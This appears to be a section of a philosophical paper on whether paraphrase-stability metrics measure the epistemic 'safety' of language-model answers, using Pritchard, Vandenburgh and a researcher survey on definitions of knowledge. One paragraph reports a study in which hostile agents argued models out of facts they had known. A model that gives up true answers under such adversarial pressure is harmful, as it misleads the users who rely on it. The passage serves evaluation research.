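When an item's correct answer never changes, strict accuracy tests for both safety and something like Nozick's adherence, the requirement to go on believing a truth in close cases. Testing for both is useful to someone who needs an answer every time, but it is too demanding as a test of safety alone.

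Strict accuracy and safety-matched accuracy can differ greatly for models that often abstain. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's original accuracy was 19.8% and its strict accuracy was 7.6%, and it abstained much more often after rewording. Its safety-matched accuracy could be anywhere between the two. Calculating it would require the label of every response, which evaluators already have if they record abstentions separately.

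Abstaining can also make an answer look safer than the evidence supports. A model that answers only the original wording and abstains on every variant gets full credit, although nobody has tested its answer in a close case. If a model answers five of ten variants correctly and abstains on the rest, the 95% upper bound on its error rate when it does answer is 45%. If it answers all ten correctly, the bound is 26%. Evaluators should report the share of variants answered alongside the score.

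Some responses that scorers mark wrong don't express false beliefs either. Ball distinguishes complete from incomplete answers. If Amy, Bob and Charlie came to a party, "Amy came" is a correct but incomplete answer to "Who came?" Similarly, a model that replies "in the 1750s" when asked for Mozart's year of birth has answered incompletely but hasn't said anything false.

An answer that names something nonexistent is harder to classify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hawthorne would count a belief with no truth value in a close case as an error, because it fails as an attempt at a true belief. None of the leading safety theorists discusses the question. If a model attributes a novel to an author who doesn't exist, Hawthorne's rule gives a reason to count the answer as wrong rather than as an abstention.

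### Which variants are close?

Safety-matched accuracy gives every variant a veto, which suits the versions of safety that allow no errors in close cases. Pritchard's version allows a few errors, but none in the very close cases. To apply it, an evaluator could give each variant a weight *u*ⱼ that rises with its closeness. A correct original answer would then pass if the model gave no wrong answer to a very close variant and if

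Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σⱼ *u*ⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ ≤ *t*

where *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers the variant and 0 if it abstains, and *t* is the tolerance for error. Abstentions drop out of both sums because Pritchard considers only cases in which the person forms a belief.

Suppose a model answers all ten variants of an item. Three are very close and have a weight of 1 each, and seven are less close and have a weight of 0.5 each, for a total of 6.5. If the tolerance is 10%, one wrong answer among the seven passes, because the weighted error rate is 0.5/6.5, or about 8%. Two wrong answers among the seven, or one among the three, give about 15%, which fails. Pritchard sets neither the weights nor the tolerance, so the evaluator has to choose them, preferably before seeing the results.

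Similarity between texts is a poor guide to closeness. Deleting "not" from a question alters only a few characters but reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Vandenburgh makes the same point about images. Moving a patient a few centimetres can change most of the pixels in an X-ray, even though the patient could easily have stood in the new position. A hacker could also replace a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, making the two images identical. Much about the world would have to change for this to happen.

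Vandenburgh finds it plausible that a case is close if its probability is above some threshold. A program that mistakes SARS for Covid can then give safe Covid diagnoses in a hospital where SARS is rare, but not in one where it is common. By this standard, evaluators should find out how people word their questions. A Swahili version of a question would be close for a service with many Swahili speakers and remote for one with none.

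Pritchard separates closeness from probability. As *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) explains, an unlikely event can be close if a small change would bring it about, while a fairly likely event can be remote. A typing error may be close even though hardly anyone makes it. If a model fails only when a question contains that error, its answer is safe by the probability standard but unsafe by Pritchard's.

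Vandenburgh argues that safety doesn't require an algorithm to withstand every possible attack, only those likely enough to occur. People can know that an animal is a zebra even though a trickster could have disguised a mule. By the same reasoning, wordings from a model trained to provoke errors matter only if they are likely enough to occur.

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) shows how much can depend on this judgement. Two models, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B, each answered 85% of a set of factual questions correctly on their own. After a discussion with three attacking agents, GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer on 80% of the facts it had known, and HY3 on 25%. Such a discussion is a remote case for someone who consults either model alone, but it may be a close one for a company that lets its models debate with agents it doesn't control.

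### Stable answers that aren't safe

A model can answer every variant correctly and still be right only because of luck in its training. Suppose it learned the date of a battle from one web page that had the date right, while most of the pages that might have been in its training data had it wrong. The model gives the correct date however the question is worded, but a slightly different selection of pages would have taught it the wrong one. Paraphrasing can't reveal this because every variant goes to the same trained model. Close cases can have different pasts, so a case in which the model was trained on the other selection may well be close.

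Whether the answer is safe also depends on how broadly we describe the method. The answer is safe if the method is "answering with this trained model", because a model trained on other pages then uses a different method, but it is unsafe if the method is "learning dates from the web". The narrow description would make the answer safe without making it look any more like knowledge. *Safety lotteries and failures of the imagination* uses the term "safe ignorance" for safe beliefs that aren't knowledge. For example, in a lottery where any different result is extremely remote, a belief about who will lose is safe even though the believer doesn't know it.

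Facts that change over time are a closer parallel to the stopped clock. Suppose a model without web access finished training in January and correctly names a country's prime minister in June, however the user words the question. It would have given the same name if the prime minister had changed in May. The answer is stable because the model's information is fixed, but it is correct only because the prime minister has not changed since training.

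A constant answer can also be right by luck. Suppose a model answers "English" whenever someone asks what language a poet wrote in, and 60 of the 100 poets in a test wrote in English. Its strict accuracy and safety-matched accuracy are both 60%, and its retention rate is 100%. It would have given the same answer for any poet, so none of the 60 correct answers shows that it can tell one poet's language from another's. An evaluator can detect this by comparing answers across poets, but not by comparing answers to paraphrases of the same question.

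Evidence that a model uses an irrelevant cue is not enough to show that its answer is unsafe. Vandenburgh describes a program that has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and is also given a second number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and reports 1 if *z* is above 0.5. The calculation uses *y*, which is irrelevant, but the program is always right. If *x* is 0, then *z* is 0, and if *x* is 1, then *z* is either 1 or 1.3.

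Finally, the variants may be too few or too similar to include the wordings that cause errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) trained over 2,000 probes to separate true from false statements using models' internal states. Across four model families and four datasets, the probes did worse as the statements looked less like the models' pre-training data. A set of paraphrases in common phrasing could therefore miss the wordings where a model is weakest. This evidence is indirect, because a model can still answer correctly when a probe misreads its internal state.

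### Fragile answers that may still be knowledge

A wrong answer to a variant doesn't always mean that the original answer fell short of knowledge. There are several other explanations:

- The variant may ask something else. If "Who composed the opera *Carmen*?" becomes "Who wrote *Carmen*?", the model may name Prosper Mérimée, who wrote the novella, instead of Georges Bizet. Both answers are true.
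- The model may make an output slip, such as working out the correct option and then giving the wrong letter. A student who ticks the wrong box by accident doesn't thereby believe the wrong answer.
- The variant may be too remote, like a discussion with three hostile agents for a model that normally works alone.
- The variant may lead the model to use a different method, such as guessing at once when it would otherwise have reasoned. An error by a different method counts against safety only if the two methods are similar enough.
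- Knowledge may not require safety. If Bogardus is right about the clock threatened by a radioactive isotope, a person can know something that they could easily have got wrong.

A changed answer can be a slip, rather than a change of belief, only if a model's belief is defined as something other than its answer. In the cases Shi and colleagues describe, including the one where the model's answer for the location of Acolman changed from Mexico to Pakistan, the model's internal representation also shifted towards items associated with the wrong answer. This suggests that the changes were more than slips, at least in these hand-picked cases.

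Their measurements also show how hard it is to tell when a model has changed its method. For each item, they measured how far the model's internal state just before the answer moved when the question changed, leaving out shifts common to all items. They divided this distance by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. If the result is *d*, the item's stability score is

1 / (1 + *d*)

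Qwen2.5-7B had an average score of 0.407 on factual items, which implies that *d* averaged at least 1.45. Changing how a question was asked therefore typically moved the internal state further than the distance between two different facts, yet the model was still 81% accurate on these items. If every large internal movement counted as a new method, hardly any variant would test the original method, and nearly all correct answers would count as safe by default.

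### Five definitions that leave out safety

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed researchers about them. None of the five includes the safety condition. The table's last two columns show the share of each group that agreed or disagreed with a plain statement of each definition, where the paper reports it.

| Philosopher cited | What a model must do to know something | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
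|---|---|---|---|
| Sartwell | Believe a truth and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Nozick | Believe a truth and have a justification for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Williamson | Have the proposition in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Zagzebski | Believe a truth for reasons that aim only at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
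| Austin | Hold a true belief that probably leads to other relevant true beliefs | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Two of these philosophers are known for conditions about what a person would believe in other possible cases, Nozick for sensitivity and Williamson for safety, but neither condition appears in the definition attributed to him. Zagzebski's definition comes closest to the purpose of safety, since she proposed it partly in response to Gettier's cases. To test whether a model meets her definition, an evaluator would have to look at how the model arrived at its answer, for example by distinguishing recall from guessing.

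Fierro and colleagues cite researchers who use a paraphrase test but do not propose one themselves. They also point out an inconsistency in work on editing what models know. This work often counts a fact as known after one correct completion, but counts an edit as successful only if it holds across paraphrases.

Their own protocol for Sartwell's definition tests the facts that follow from a belief. When they asked Llama-3 8B about platypuses, it answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model doesn't know that they are by Sartwell's definition. It does know by the definition based on justification, because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation, and by Austin's, because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs leads to the truth about most mammals.

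The verdict under Sartwell's definition seems harsh, because people accept "Mammals do not lay eggs" as a generalisation while knowing about exceptions, and the model's explanation described monotremes as mammals that lay eggs. Still, paraphrasing would miss this kind of conflict, because a model could affirm in every wording that platypuses are mammals and still hold other beliefs that contradict it.

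Sartwell's definition is still closer to strict accuracy than safety is. A faithful paraphrase follows from the original statement, so a model that meets the definition must believe the paraphrase too. Failing to believe it counts against the model even if the model asserts nothing false. The definition therefore gives a reason to penalise abstentions that safety does not give.

The survey had 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers answered no and 11% yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% answering no and 34% yes. Larger shares, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, accepted that such models could know things in theory. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that any non-human entity could have knowledge.

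These views come from volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts in 2024, so they are a rough guide at best, and opinions may have changed as the models have. Still, they show that anyone who calls a stable answer "knowledge" is taking a side in an open dispute.

### Three interpretations of the metrics

A well-designed stability test can measure one limited kind of safety, a user's protection against error from an unlucky choice of words. The evaluator would fix the prompting set-up as the method, choose wordings that users could easily have used, verify them, and score abstentions separately. Safety-matched accuracy would then estimate how many answers are safe in this sense. But the answers about the battle, the prime minister and the poets would all pass, although the model could easily have been wrong about the first two and can't distinguish the poets' languages.

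The proposal also requires the evaluator to decide which variants are close before deciding whether the model knows the answer. This fits Pritchard's account but not Williamson's, which, as Bogardus explains, is deliberately circular.

People who think that models have no beliefs, or who reject the safety condition, may prefer to say instead that the metrics measure something else, such as how strongly wording affects a model's output. That description is accurate, but the results are still relevant to knowledge. If a user believed a correct answer but could easily have phrased the question in a way that produced a wrong one, the user was at risk of error whether or not the model has beliefs.

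The best supported interpretation is that stability is one-sided evidence about safety. On the versions of safety that allow no errors, one wrong answer to a close variant, reached by the same method, proves that the original answer was unsafe. Correct answers cannot prove that it was safe, however many there are, because the model might get the next variant wrong and because some close cases involve different facts or different training. On Pritchard's version, a wrong answer proves that the original was unsafe only if the variant is very close.

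A flip shows that the original correct answer was not safe only if someone has checked that the variant is valid. Suppose half of a model's original correct answers are safe, and the model answers every valid variant of those items correctly. On the other half, it fails each valid variant 20% of the time. Each item has five variants. Overall, 4% of variants are invalid, and the scorer always marks the model's responses to them wrong.

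| Result over five variants | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Conclusion from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 82% | 27% | 75% likely to be safe |
| At least one marked wrong, variants unchecked | 18% | 73% | 80% likely to be unsafe |
| At least one wrong answer to a variant confirmed as valid | 0% | 66% | Certain to be unsafe |

A flip is much stronger evidence than a clean record only if evaluators have confirmed that the variant is valid, close to the original and correctly scored. Without that check, it is only slightly stronger, because nearly a fifth of the safe answers also appear to fail.
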